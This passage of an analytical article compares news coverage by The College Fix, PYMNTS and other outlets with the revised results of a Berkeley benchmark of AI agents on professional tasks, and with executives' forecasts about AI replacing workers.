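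Re-sorting can't explain the whole drop, since Codex also passed fewer tasks overall. Stricter scoring scripts could also have removed some passes. But if re-sorting caused most of the drop, then "below 1%" mainly shows that the organizers became better at collecting tasks that agents fail. The two averages describe different sets of tasks, so they don't show a decline in what agents can do, and the second doesn't correct an error in the first.

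The new average was public by the end of June. Snorkel AI gave it as "below 1%" in its introduction to the talk and in the transcript, nearly three weeks before the College Fix article.

### Did every agent score zero on the hardest tasks?

In the October paper, four of the 15 main configurations each passed one of the 38 tasks in the hardest tier, a pass rate of 2.6%. They are GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw, Cursor and Droid (another commercial harness), and Opus 4.7 in Cursor. The other 11, including the top-ranked configuration, passed none, so saying that every leading agent scored 0% on this tier is close to the truth but wrong. Four passes in 570 attempts give an average of 0.7%, which agrees with the abstract's figure of below 1%.

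GPT-5.5 passed nothing in Codex or OpenClaw, but three of the four passes involve GPT-5.5, each in a different harness. The claim that "GPT-5.5 scored zero on the hardest tasks" is therefore true only for Codex and OpenClaw.

Late additions to the table don't make the statement correct either. The three configurations with GPT-5.5 were already on Snorkel AI's leaderboard on June 9, with the same overall pass rates as in October, so their results on the hardest tier were most likely the same too. Only Cursor with Opus 4.7 seems to have been added later, since its overall pass rate of 20.4% would have put it in the June top ten, and it isn't there. The statement was further off in the first version of the paper, because Codex itself had three passes.

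An accurate sentence would be that most agents passed none of the hardest tasks and no agent passed more than one. The difference between passing none and passing one means very little, because an agent with a 5% chance of passing each task would still fail all 38 about one time in seven. A score of zero on these tasks is good evidence that an agent can't do such work reliably, but it doesn't show whether the agent would never succeed or would succeed occasionally.

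By coincidence, the figure 2.6% appears in both versions of the paper with different meanings. The first version gave it as the average over all configurations, while the October version gives it as the score of the best configurations on the same tier. A reporter checking an old article against the current paper would find 2.6% and could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

### Old figures in the researchers' own texts

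The organizers' announcements mixed old and new figures from the start. On its launch page, Snorkel AI wrote that the best agent passes "just 26% of tasks overall", above a leaderboard listing the same agent at 25.0%. The text also used the old 2.6% average for the hardest tier. Evidently the text came from the first version of the paper and the leaderboard from newer results.

In its July 15 newsletter, Berkeley RDI reported that Codex with the new GPT-5.6 had fully passed 30.6% of the tasks. Later in the same issue, it described ALE as so hard that "the best agent passes just 25.2%", against 82.0% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work that agents do by typing commands. The 25.2% was an outdated figure from the first version's results, and it covered only ALE-CLI, a subset of tasks that an agent can attempt without a graphical desktop. In the October paper, the corresponding figure for Codex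 with GPT-5.5 is 23.3% of 105 tasks.

That mix-up probably also explains why the newsletter said ALE's tasks covered 40 of the 55 fields, when the paper claims all 55. The Full-Spectrum tier has at least one task for every field, and 42 of its tasks are in ALE-CLI. The figure of 40 is most likely the number of fields that subset covers.

These slips are small, and the agents still fail most of the tasks, but they make it harder to blame the press alone for outdated numbers. When PYMNTS used 26.2% on July 24, it repeated a figure that the researchers had published and then replaced in a table, while a rounded version stayed in the launch text. The College Fix combined the old 2.6% average with an overall score "below 25 percent", which fits the later results but not the first version's 26.2%. A journalist could have taken both numbers from the organizers' material without noticing that they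 came from different sets of tasks.

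## What The College Fix and PYMNTS wrote, checked against the paper

Nearly every number in the two July articles matches a figure the Berkeley group published, and the problems are mostly in how the writers combined and explained those numbers. The College Fix applied a phrase about the hardest tasks to the score for all tasks. PYMNTS used figures the group had already replaced, and presented a forecast about what agents will be able to do as one about replacing workers.

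### The College Fix's headline

The headline "'Far from human level': AI models score below 25% on job tasks" makes the quoted phrase read as a verdict on the whole exam. The score covers every task the group ran, but the Berkeley researchers wrote "far from human level" about only the hardest quarter.

In its third paragraph, The College Fix quoted that sentence and the one before it, about the "meaningful fraction" of tasks agents can solve, so anyone who reads that far can see which tasks the phrase refers to.

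The word "score" is a smaller problem. The best agent earned full marks on 24% of the tasks, but readers of a site about universities will probably think it earned 24% of the marks, as a student with that score would have. With partial credit counted, the same agent averaged about 42 out of 100. "Pass fewer than 25% of job tasks" would have been accurate without being longer. Further down, the reporter calls the figure a "passage rate", but also writes that the systems "failed to complete more than one-fourth of the test correctly", which could mean they got as much as three quarters of it right.

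The article also calls the tested systems "language models" and the winner "ChatGPT-5.5". ChatGPT is OpenAI's chat product, and the group didn't test it. The winner was the model GPT-5.5 working through Codex, and the harness made some difference. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the tasks in Codex, 21.1% in OpenClaw and 19.1% in Droid, according to Sun and colleagues' results table. Someone who has only typed questions into ChatGPT could easily misunderstand what failed, since the exam gave the model a whole computer and up to five hours.

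### Two results for the same tier

According to the "Key Takeaways" box at the top of the College Fix article, the models averaged "a mere 2.6 percent" on the most challenging tasks. But in the body, the reporter quotes Berkeley as saying that "every frontier agent we tested, including Fable 5, achieved a 0% success rate" on the hardest tier. These can't both be true of the same results, because if every agent scored 0%, the average would also be 0%.

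The 2.6% comes from the first version of the paper. The 0% comes from Berkeley's description of the revised results, which is slightly wrong, since a few agents had each passed one task. The reporter quoted Berkeley's sentence accurately and would have had to read a dense table of more than 30 configurations to find the mistake. The conflict between 2.6% and 0% was much easier to notice, because both numbers were in the article. The difference matters little in practice, since both figures mean that agents almost never complete these tasks.

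The article also quotes Berkeley's description of "more than 1,500 expert-sourced tasks spanning 55 occupations" and then gives the pass rates, without mentioning that the agents attempted only about 150 of those tasks. Berkeley calls the 55 categories "occupations", but they are fields, each of which can contain several occupations.

### What Sun told The College Fix

Unlike PYMNTS, The College Fix put questions to Yiyou Sun. His answers take up much of the second half of its article and fit the headline poorly.

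Sun said one of the most surprising results was that the models "still lack practical experience when it comes to execution-heavy workflows". Asked which skills AI might still struggle with, he named choosing how to do a task and changing methods when something fails. The paper's detailed failure data show more errors of approach than gaps in specialist knowledge, and his answer fits those data better than the paper's own summary does.

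Sun also said it was too early to draw conclusions about the rate of progress, and that he expected many of the current limitations "to improve substantially over time" as developers worked on them. The headline describes results from one point in time.

Sun told the reporter that the nature of the work matters more than the industry in how AI affects jobs. Repetitive work produces a lot of data that AI companies can collect, verify and train on, so he expects AI to learn it sooner. Occupations built on routine, well-defined procedures would face disruption first, "even if current pass rates remain relatively low", while roles that involve many decisions would be affected later.

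So the lead researcher doesn't treat a low pass rate as reassurance about jobs. The College Fix deserves credit for printing this and putting a version of it in the takeaways box. But Sun's prediction is an opinion about how AI companies train their systems, and the exam didn't test it. The group didn't sort its tasks by how repetitive they are. The closest evidence is the difference in results between fields. Agents did best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment. Sun and colleagues suggest that the differences partly reflect training, which covers work close to programming far more than other specialized work.

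If Sun is right about verification, the exam may also be a poor guide to how long its tasks will stay hard for AI. ALE includes only work that a program can check, and Sun lists ease of checking among the things that make work quick to automate. The argument is incomplete, since most of the tasks aren't repetitive. Still, the exam contains little of the decision-heavy work that he expects to last longest, which is also the hardest kind for a script to score.

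*AI模型職場任務實測失靈 頂尖技術通過率僅24%* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign coverage published in Chinese on July 22, credits the remark about the nature of the work to Dawn Song. The College Fix attributes it to Sun, whom its reporter questioned, so the digest probably confused the study's two leaders.

The College Fix article quotes only one outside source, Peyton Hornberger, a spokesperson for the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI. She said that AI may not be able to replace humans completely yet, but that it is "trending towards a fully automated workforce" and already codes better than virtually all humans. She asked for independent testing and openness about what the systems can do, because without a standard benchmark, policymakers struggle to judge companies' self-reported results.

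The headline gives AI a failing grade, and the article then cites a spokesperson who thinks AI may automate all work, without explaining how the two fit together. A comparison in the paper would have helped. Codex with GPT-5.5 completes 82% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench but only 23.3% of ALE's command-line tasks. Agents can be very strong on the shorter technical jobs that earlier tests measured and still fail most of these longer ones.

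The reporter also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for comment, and neither replied. OpenAI had already published a better result, which the reporter could have found by searching. On July 10, *OpenAI发布GPT-5.6系列模型，主打性价比与多智能体协作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reported OpenAI's score of 53.6 for its new GPT-5.6 Sol on professional workflows in 55 fields, 13.1 points above Fable 5.

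### "3 out of 4" and "all the assignments"

The "3 out of 4" in the PYMNTS headline is a fair rounding. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 26.2% of its tasks and failed 73.8%, or 110 of 149. Under the revised pass rate of 24.0%, it failed 76%.

But this is the best system's result, and "AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks" sounds like a statement about agents in general. The 15 main configurations in the revised table passed about 17% on average, so they failed roughly five tasks in six. Taken literally, the headline understates the typical agent's failure rate. PYMNTS did explain in the body that the figure belonged to the best performer, and it identified that system more precisely than anything in the College Fix article did, as "OpenAI's Codex tool running on its GPT-5.5 model".

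The sentence that gives the pass rate has a bigger problem. The article says that researchers gathered 1,490 assignments and that Codex "completed 26.2% of all the assignments correctly", which would be about 390. Codex completed 39, because the researchers ran it only on the released tasks. The percentage is correct for those tasks, but nobody measured Codex on the full pool. It might well have done better there, since Claude Code with Opus 4.7, the only agent tested on the full pool, passed a larger share of it than of the released tasks.

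PYMNTS also writes that the graders gave "no partial credit for a good try". That is true of the pass rate, but the scoring scripts do award partial credit, and the paper reports the resulting mean score beside the pass rate for every configuration and tier. The article doesn't mention this second measure. The omission probably doesn't make agents look much worse than they are, since Codex averaged about 24 points out of 100 on the tasks it failed. But it hides the difference between the tiers, because failed tasks in the easiest tier received nearly half marks.

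### Figures from a replaced version

All the pass rates in the PYMNTS article come from the first version of the paper. On June 12, six weeks before the article appeared, Sun and colleagues posted a second version with the 24.0% overall figure and an average below 1% on the hardest tier.

PYMNTS linked its claims to the paper's general page and PDF addresses, which open the newest version. A reader who clicked on July 24 to check the 26.2% would have found 24.0%. The writer may have worked from a saved copy or another outlet's summary. The Berkeley group was still using some of the old numbers itself, which makes the mistake easier to understand, but the article attributes its figures to the paper, not the group's promotional texts.

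The old figures in the PYMNTS article made AI look better than the new ones do. The article gives Codex a pass rate of 42.4% on the easier tier and 8.6% on the hardest, while the paper's second version gives 38.1% and zero. Every pass rate that PYMNTS printed for a particular agent was higher than its replacement, except one that was already zero.

Because PYMNTS relied on the first version, it also left out Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model in the June 12 results, which passed 22.0% of the tasks. It uses Claude Code with Opus 4.7 to represent Anthropic and correctly reports that this system failed all of the hardest tasks, but Opus 4.7 passed one of them when the group ran it in Cursor. The article therefore makes the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems look larger than it does in the June 12 table.

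### The "enormous" $630

To show that money doesn't solve the problem, PYMNTS writes that "one version of the test threw enormous computing resources at the problem". That version cost $630, used 763 million tokens, and succeeded 2.9% of the time.

This was one agent, ALE-Claw running Opus 4.7, not a version of the test. The $630 paid for its attempts at all 35 tasks in the hardest tier, an average of $18 each, and it passed one. Sun and colleagues put the average cost of an attempt by a leading agent lower, at $3 to $10. But $18 buys very little of a professional's time, and many of these projects took professionals days or weeks. In a talk that Snorkel AI published in June, the presenters mentioned another evaluation that had cost $4,000 for 100 tasks, or $40 each.

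But the cost per task is misleadingly low, because almost all of the attempts failed. The $630 bought one complete piece of work. That could still be a bargain if the project would have taken a specialist a week, but a customer would receive 35 outputs that looked finished and wouldn't know which one was good. Checking them would take an expert's time, which could easily cost more than the computing. The exam avoids this expense because it already has the reference answers.

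PYMNTS goes on to say that, according to the researchers, spending more "doesn't reliably make an AI agent better at this kind of work". Sun and colleagues do write something close to this, but their evidence is a comparison of different agents. These are results for the hardest tier from the June 12 version:

| Configuration | Cost of all 38 tasks | Cost per task | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
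| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | $61 | $1.60 | 1 |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | $107 | $2.80 | 1 |
| Cursor, Opus 4.7 | $588 | $15.50 | 1 |
| ALE-Claw, Opus 4.7 | $594 | $15.60 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | $840 | $22.10 | 0 |

This tier had too few passes to show much about whether spending more improves results. The results for all tasks are better evidence. Cursor's overall pass rate was 20.4% with both its own model, Composer 2.5, and Opus 4.7, but running all three tiers cost about $87 with Composer 2.5 and about $2,000 with Opus 4.7.

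So an expensive agent isn't reliably better than a cheap one. Finding out whether a given agent improves with a larger budget would require running it on the same tasks with different budgets. The closest thing to that is the rerun of Codex, which took nearly five times as long as the earlier run and passed slightly fewer tasks. That supports the PYMNTS wording, although it is only one agent. The $630 case doesn't support it, because the article never reports what the same agent achieved for less.

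### Why agents fail, according to PYMNTS

PYMNTS attributes the results to the length of the work. It says an agent might answer a single finance question correctly but fail when it has to gather data, check its own work and produce a usable report. It describes staying on track through a long sequence as what "today's AI systems mostly can't do reliably". The article states this as fact, without citing anyone.

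The main evidence it cites is the "gap" between 26.2% overall and 2.6% on the hardest tier, which "shows exactly where today's AI agents are useful". But the 26.2% belongs to the best agent and the 2.6% is an average over all of them, so part of the gap is simply the difference between the best agent and the rest. In the same version of the paper, Codex itself went from 26.2% to 8.6%, a fall of 17.6 points instead of 23.6. (In the June 12 version it fell from 24.0% to zero, so a like-for-like comparison with current figures would have given PYMNTS a stronger case.)

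The tiers don't measure task length either, because the group sorted tasks partly by how often agents passed them. A short task that no agent can do may belong in the hardest tier. Harder tasks did tend to take agents longer. Claude Code with Fable 5 averaged about 1.1 hours on Near-Term tasks and 1.8 hours on tasks in the hardest tier. Cursor with GPT-5.5 was an exception, averaging about 44 minutes on Near-Term tasks and 33 minutes on the hardest ones. A long running time can mean that a job has many steps or that the agent is stuck on one of them.

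The paper's main text attributes the failures to missing domain knowledge, which differs from the article's explanation. The detailed breakdown gives PYMNTS some support. In 17% of the failures the group analyzed, the agent stopped before producing everything, which fits the idea that agents don't see long jobs through. Sun's remark to The College Fix about changing methods after a failure fits too. But the largest category, at 30%, was choosing the wrong strategy, which an agent can do in the first minute. To show that length itself is the problem, the group would have to give agents the same work in short and long forms. ALE contains only the long form, so the contrast with "a single finance question" is the article's own illustration, not a result.

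PYMNTS is too generous in its subheading that agents "Handle Simpler Tasks Well". Its own figures for the easier tier are about 30% for the top performers and 42.4% for Codex, so even the best agent failed more than half of those tasks. The tasks also aren't simple by ordinary standards, because they too are complete professional projects. They are in that tier because current agents can do at least part of them.

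### From "surpass" to "replace"

The PYMNTS article opens by presenting the exam as a test of a "bold prediction" that agents will replace people in most knowledge jobs "within one to two years". It then quotes Sun, who describes a different prediction, that agents "will surpass humans in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027".

The exam measures only what agents can do, and agents could surpass people at a job years before employers replaced anyone. PYMNTS also made the deadline later. "Within one to two years" of the article's date runs to July 2028, beyond the period in Sun's version. In the description it supplies for search engines, PYMNTS instead made the deadline earlier, writing that "AI agents were supposed to be taking over jobs by now."

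That description also says Berkeley tested the "promise" against real work "and it didn't hold up". But according to the article's opening paragraph, the deadline was still at least a year away.

PYMNTS took its quotation from Sun from another site, FrontierNews.ai, which it credited with a link, and didn't interview Sun itself. The quotation closely matches the content of Sun's June 9 post, but most of the words are different. FrontierNews.ai may have asked Sun the question again, or it may have paraphrased the post and put quotation marks around the result. Either way, the statement dates from the benchmark's launch or repeats what Sun said then. The College Fix had published Sun's more cautious remarks about the pace of progress five days before the PYMNTS article, which doesn't use them.

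### Advice for finance departments

PYMNTS ends by advising companies to use agents for "narrower, well-defined tasks" and people for work that needs judgment and accountability. This is reasonable advice, and it makes the article more useful than its headline because readers learn that agents can already do some tasks well.

The article presents the 26.2% as the "useful signal" behind this advice, but the exam included no narrow tasks. Its makers rejected workflows that take one or two clicks, and they required outputs that a program can check, which excludes most open-ended work. The pass rate is for projects between those extremes. It gives a company a good reason not to hand a whole project to an agent without supervision, but it doesn't support the recommendation to use agents on small tasks.

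PYMNTS used the overall average, but the paper's breakdown by field was more relevant to readers who work in finance, because business and legal tasks were among those agents did best on. In the talk published by Snorkel AI, Sun also said that the breakdown is more useful than the average.

The article adds figures from surveys by PYMNTS Intelligence, the company's research arm. More than eight in ten chief financial officers (CFOs) at large companies use AI for accounts payable or are seriously considering it. Close to 7% of US CFOs have agents working in live finance operations, and another 5% are testing them. PYMNTS says these early deployments are concentrated in structured, repeatable tasks with clear rules.

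These figures are evidence about actual workplaces, which the exam can't provide, but they aren't directly comparable. The larger one combines companies that use AI with companies that are only considering it, and it covers any kind of AI in one department of large firms. The 7% comes from a different study and covers only agents. One would expect low adoption if agents weren't reliable enough for finance, but also for any new software that handles a company's money. Low adoption therefore can't confirm the exam's result, although the article says that the division of labor it recommends "mirrors what's already happening in corporate finance".

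### How much the headline matters

PYMNTS places a registration form directly below the opening paragraph. Visitors who don't fill it in see only the headline, the "1 in 4" figure, the forecast about replacing workers and Sun's quotation. Those parts contrast the exam with the forecast most starkly. The advice, the survey figures and the results for each tier come after the form.

Headlines can also affect people who read the whole article. Ullrich Ecker, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, and his colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014). In one experiment, participants read short factual and opinion articles under headlines that emphasized either the main point or a secondary one. One article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2% in the past year but fallen by 10% over a decade, so a headline about the rise would be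 true but misleading. Misleading headlines made people worse at remembering the details of the factual articles, but distorted their conclusions only when the articles were opinion pieces.

The College Fix article contains both kinds of material, since it reports pass rates and Sun's opinion about which jobs AI will disrupt. If the same effects apply, its readers would be less likely to remember that agents solve "a meaningful fraction" of the tasks, and might think Sun was more dismissive of the threat to jobs than he was. The experiment used different headlines and texts, so it can't show how large either effect would be for this article. Its participants also had the full text, unlike PYMNTS visitors who leave at the registration form.

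## How other outlets told the same story

Six other outlets, in five countries, reported the Berkeley results between June 10 and July 24. They used nearly the same numbers to answer different questions: which company had the better model, whether readers' jobs were safe, or how well AI had done. The six come from searches and aren't a representative sample of the coverage, so they can't show how common each angle was.

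### Which model won?

Franzen led the June 10 VentureBeat article with GPT-5.5's "surprise upset" of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 the day before, so its loss to an older OpenAI model was newsworthy.

Codex with GPT-5.5 led Claude Code with Fable 5 by 24.0% to 22.0%, or about three tasks. That lead comes entirely from tasks that only one of the agents passed. If there were just three such tasks and Codex passed them all, two equally good agents would produce a split that lopsided, in one direction or the other, 25% of the time. If there were 25, split 14 to 11, they would produce a gap at least that large about 69% of the time. A three-task lead is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better, whatever the task-by-task results were.

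Codex appears to have been rerun after June 9, which changed its total by one and a half tasks, half of its lead over Fable 5.

A different harness could have reversed the headline, because GPT-5.5's pass rates in OpenClaw and Droid were both below Fable 5's in Claude Code. But in Codex, GPT-5.5 also had the higher mean score in all three difficulty tiers, though by less than two points in the two easier ones.

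Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, so some of the work credited to Fable 5 may have come from that model. Yixiao Huang, one of the benchmark's authors, announced on June 12 that the team could "confirm the downgrade of Claude Fable 5". Huang (2026) didn't explain the word "downgrade" or give a number, but it most likely refers to this rerouting. Four more passes would have put Fable 5 in first place, so even a small effect could have changed the ranking.

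Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on what the reader wants to know. The 22.0% was the relevant score for a company choosing a product in June, because the product would have had the same safeguards. The score is a less reliable guide to which developer had built the more capable model.

Other tests of professional work put the two models in the opposite order. The Remote Labor Index measures how often its judges consider AI's work on a project at least as good as a human's. Fable 5 reached 15.8% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 also came first on AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 office tasks, although it fully solved only 3% of them. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* emphasized the low score in its headline rather than the winner. Both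 tests differ from ALE in their tasks and scoring, so these results don't prove Franzen's ranking wrong, but they are a good reason not to generalize from it.

In the July 22 report for the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, 林 described the top of the table more cautiously, writing that Fable 5 completed about as many tasks as GPT-5.5 and Cursor's Composer 2.5 but cost 4 to 12 times as much per completed task. That range may be too low, because Fable 5's attempts at the hardest tier alone cost nearly ten times as much as Composer 2.5's attempts at all three tiers. For most buyers, a cost difference of that size would matter more than a three-task lead.

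### Is my job safe?

On July 21, the Israeli news site ynet told readers afraid of losing their jobs to AI that the study would calm them. In *מפחדים לאבד את העבודה ל-AI?*, קאהאן (2026) called the results unambiguous and wrote that they cast doubt on promises that autonomous agents would replace human workers.

The article probably drew on The College Fix, which had published its own article less than two days earlier, on the evening of July 19 in the US. Both articles wrongly call the winning model "ChatGPT-5.5", misplace the apostrophe in the exam's name ("Agent's Last Exam"), and give finance, law and manufacturing as the sample fields. One match could be a coincidence, but all three are hard to explain without a shared source.

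The College Fix may in turn have taken its angle from Berkeley's student newspaper, the Daily Californian, which wrote in June that the benchmark was "testing AI capabilities in more than 50 industries". The College Fix opened by saying that researchers had "tested their capabilities in more than 50 industries", and it used the same "below 25" threshold in its headline. It also ran its own interview with Yiyou Sun, which makes ynet's reassurance hard to defend.

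Sun had warned that routine occupations would probably face disruption first, despite the low pass rates. An average over 55 fields doesn't show whether a particular job is safe. A bookkeeper would need to know how well agents do bookkeeping and how quickly that is changing, but the ynet headline presents the average as an answer for everyone.

Kahan also wrote that, according to the researchers, the agents' main weakness was a lack of practical experience with complex workflows rather than a lack of data. Sun did mention practical experience to The College Fix, but he didn't contrast it with data. He said in the same interview that repetitive work is easier to automate because it produces so much data to train on. If anything, he thinks agents lack practical experience because AI companies have had little suitable training material for complex workflows.

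林 drew a different lesson from Sun's remarks, which the article credits to Dawn Song. It repeats the warning about routine, well-defined work and the point that the nature of the work matters more than the industry. It then advises Taiwanese companies to use AI for routine tasks, keep people on work that needs judgment, and not expect too much. PYMNTS gave finance departments similar advice two days later, but presented it as following from the pass rate. 林 had a better basis in the researcher's opinion about routine work. The exam's scores can't confirm the advice in either article.

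The two articles probably share a source, and both give the 24% figure and the zero on the hardest tier. But the ynet headline would make an office worker with a repetitive job feel safer, while the Taiwanese report would make the same worker feel less safe.

### Was it worth the money?

林 used at least one source besides The College Fix, but credits only foreign news reports, without naming any. The College Fix article doesn't include the cost comparison or the statement that the AI industry has invested $1.6 trillion so far. That figure appeared again on July 24 in the headline of Breizh-info's *L'IA échoue à 76 % des tâches professionnelles* (2026), which translates as "AI fails 76% of professional tasks, after 1,600 billion invested". The French site and the Taiwanese outlet probably used the same earlier report. If so, the confusion between Song and Sun may have started in that report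 and not in Taiwan.

The exam didn't measure returns on investment, though the investment figure makes the pass rate look like a poor return. Investors also weren't paying only for agents that can finish these 150 or so tasks without help. The same companies earn money from chatbots, programming tools and cloud computing. To judge the investment, a reader would need to know what it earns and what investors expect it to earn later, neither of which can be learned from a pass rate.

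Breizh-info's 76% failure rate is based on the revised success rate of 24.0%. PYMNTS, publishing later the same day, still used the old figure of 26.2%.

### How did AI do?

The Daily Californian and SecurityLab, a Russian information security news site, both covered the result in June and came closest to reporting it for its own sake.

The student newspaper gave the two leading scores and added that Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok all scored below 16%, according to the extract reprinted by the UCLA Faculty Association. Those three were at least 12 tasks behind Codex with GPT-5.5, so the table is much stronger evidence that OpenAI's best system was ahead of them than that it was ahead of Anthropic's.

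The newspaper wrongly defines a pass rate as counting only runs with "a perfect score across all tasks". By that standard, every system would have scored 0%.

The reporter also asked people who had worked on the exam about the failures. Zhenglu Li, a collaborator, said pass rates were low because too few people from different disciplines work on training AI models. This fits Sun's argument that AI companies improve what popular tests measure. Benjamin Liu, who worried most about plausible errors, added that a confident mistake can do more harm in science than no answer, since other people's work may come to depend on it.

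Results from AA-Briefcase give Liu's concern some support. According to The Decoder, weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. If this holds more generally, failures could become harder to notice as pass rates rise. That could matter to an employer as much as the number of failures, but headlines about a quarter or three quarters can't convey it.

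Antipov (2026), in *Учёные создали тест из 1490 рабочих задач для ИИ*, reported for SecurityLab that the industry's leaders completed only a quarter of the tasks. His report is the most precise in several ways. He names Codex alongside GPT-5.5 and correctly puts Fable 5 third, since GPT-5.5 also took second place in another harness. He explains that only about 10% of the tasks are public, and that the organizers publish separate results for tasks that don't need paid software, so that a high score can't be due to access to expensive programs.

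The line under his headline is much less careful. It says the automation of the future has stumbled over "simple everyday tasks", yet the article's examples include 3D modeling in Siemens NX and analyzing brain scans. A reader who saw only that line would conclude that agents can't do easy tasks, when the exam shows that they often fail at specialist work.

Antipov ends by saying that models which beat each other convincingly in press releases all give up in the same way on real work with many steps. This is a useful corrective to Franzen's headline, but it overstates how similar the models are, since Codex with GPT-5.5 passed more than five times as many tasks as OpenClaw with Grok 4.3.

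### Seven reports compared

The table covers the five outlets whose articles discussed the results in some detail, plus The College Fix and PYMNTS. The last column shows whether each article included the positive half of the Berkeley group's summary, which says that agents can already solve "a meaningful fraction" of professional tasks. Non-English headlines are translated.

| Outlet and date | Headline | Main figure | Hardest tier reported separately? | Positive half kept? |
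|---|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat (Franzen), June 10 | "Surprise upset: GPT-5.5 beats Claude Fable 5" | 24.0% | Yes, 0.0% for some systems | Not in a published summary of the article |
| SecurityLab (Antipov), June 13 | Industry leaders managed only a quarter of 1,490 work tasks | 24.0% | Yes, 0.0% for most | No |
| Daily Californian, by June 19 | AI giants score below 25 (from the web address) | 24% | Not in the reprinted extract | Not in the reprinted extract |
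| The College Fix, July 19 | "'Far from human level': AI models score below 25% on job tasks" | 24% | Yes, as both 0% and 2.6% | Yes, as a quotation |
| ynet (קאהאן), July 21 | Afraid of losing your job to AI? This study will calm you | 24% | Yes, 0% for all | Not alongside the results |
| 商傳媒 (林), July 22 | AI models break down in workplace tests, top pass rate only 24% | 24% | Yes, 0% for all | Yes, in paraphrase |
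| PYMNTS, July 24 | "AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks" | 26.2% | Yes, 2.6% on average | In its own words: agents "Handle Simpler Tasks Well" |

Most of these outlets separated the hardest tasks from the rest somewhere in the article, but none did so in the headline. The June technology reports described the results on those tasks more accurately than the later ones. Franzen and Antipov correctly wrote that "some" or "most" systems scored zero. The College Fix, ynet and 商傳媒 said every system did, as the Berkeley group's own summary had, although the results table shows otherwise.

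The outlets conveyed the positive half less well than the figures. It was clearest in the College Fix and 商傳媒 articles, whose writers both worked from Berkeley's summary. Franzen may not have been able to use it, since Song posted her version a day after his article. 林 kept both halves together and, unlike the College Fix headline, applied the comparison with humans only to the difficult tasks.

Five of the seven outlets also put "only", or its equivalent in Russian, Hebrew or Chinese, before the pass rate. The word implies that the writer expected more, but ALE was too new to have earlier scores to set that expectation. Antipov and קאהאן based it on AI companies' promises, and PYMNTS based it on a forecast. The best agent in the first Remote Labor Index results scored 2.5%. The two tests score work differently, but a reporter who knew that figure might have found 24% surprisingly high.

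## The forecasts of replaced workers and what the exam says about them

PYMNTS compared the exam with a "bold prediction" that agents would soon replace most knowledge workers, but didn't say who had made it. The best-known candidates are Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. None of their widely reported forecasts quite matches what PYMNTS described. Most had deadlines in 2027 or later, and all three men had softened their public statements by June, a month before the article.

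### Who predicted what

Sun credited "Anthropic's chief" with the forecast behind the exam. The closest match is a remark Amodei made to the Wall Street Journal in Davos in January 2025. Windows Central quotes him as expecting AI that is "better than almost all humans at almost everything" and puts this two to three years away, in 2027 or early 2028. Amodei added that he didn't know if it would happen in 2027 and that it could plausibly take longer. The Express Tribune's *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025) also quotes this doubt, but not in its headline.

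The remark was about what AI will be able to do, and Amodei was already arguing that people could stay employed after AI had taken over most of their work. In his example, reported by the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua (2025), a machine does 90% of someone's job, and that person spends all their time on the other 10% and gets ten times as much of it done.

In May 2025, he said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years. That period runs from May 2026 to May 2030.

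In January 2026 he made both forecasts in one sentence of an essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes. He wrote that AI would "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years, and that AI "more capable than everyone" might exist in only one or two. He evidently expected employers to change more slowly than the technology. The second forecast assumed that progress would continue at its current pace, which he called uncertain. PYMNTS's version, with workers replaced "within one to two years", combines the outcome of the first forecast with the deadline of the second, so the writer may have merged them.

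The other possible source is Suleyman, who told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on most or all professional tasks. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* quotes him on the work of people who use a computer, such as lawyers, accountants and project managers: "most of those tasks will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months. That puts the deadline between February and August 2027.

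The press quickly broadened the claim about "most of those tasks". Angelo (2026) reported the interview for Fortune in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, under a headline about "all white-collar work". The following week, Fortune (2026) wrote that Suleyman had predicted AI would completely automate white-collar work within a year to 18 months.

In May, a post from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2026), remarked that business and technology media were running the forecast again for no obvious reason, when three of its 18 months had already passed. One reason may be that Fortune put a new date on its story. A list of popular articles on Fortune's site in mid-May gives the date of Angelo's February piece as May 16, so anyone who found it there would have counted the 18 months from the wrong day.

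In June, at about the time the Berkeley group announced its results, Suleyman was asked about the forecast on a podcast and answered "I said 'tasks'", according to CXM's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction*. Neowin's headline, *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers*, presented this as a change of mind. He had said "tasks", but he had also named whole professions and said that AI would fully automate most of what they do, which most accountants would have taken as bad news for their jobs.

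Altman did change his mind about AI's effect on jobs so far, but he didn't take back what he had said about tasks. In June 2025 he said that AI could already perform tasks equal to those of an entry-level employee (Fortune, 2025). On May 26, 2026, he told a banking conference that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". Small (2026), in *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*, wrote that Altman had underestimated the "human part" of employment.

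Altman's old expectation is the only one of these forecasts whose deadline had passed when the PYMNTS article appeared. Two months earlier, PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Retracts AI Job Cut Prediction* had covered the speech in which he dropped it.

| Forecast | What it is about | Deadline | Position on July 24, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025: AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | Ability | 2027 to early 2028, perhaps later | Not due |
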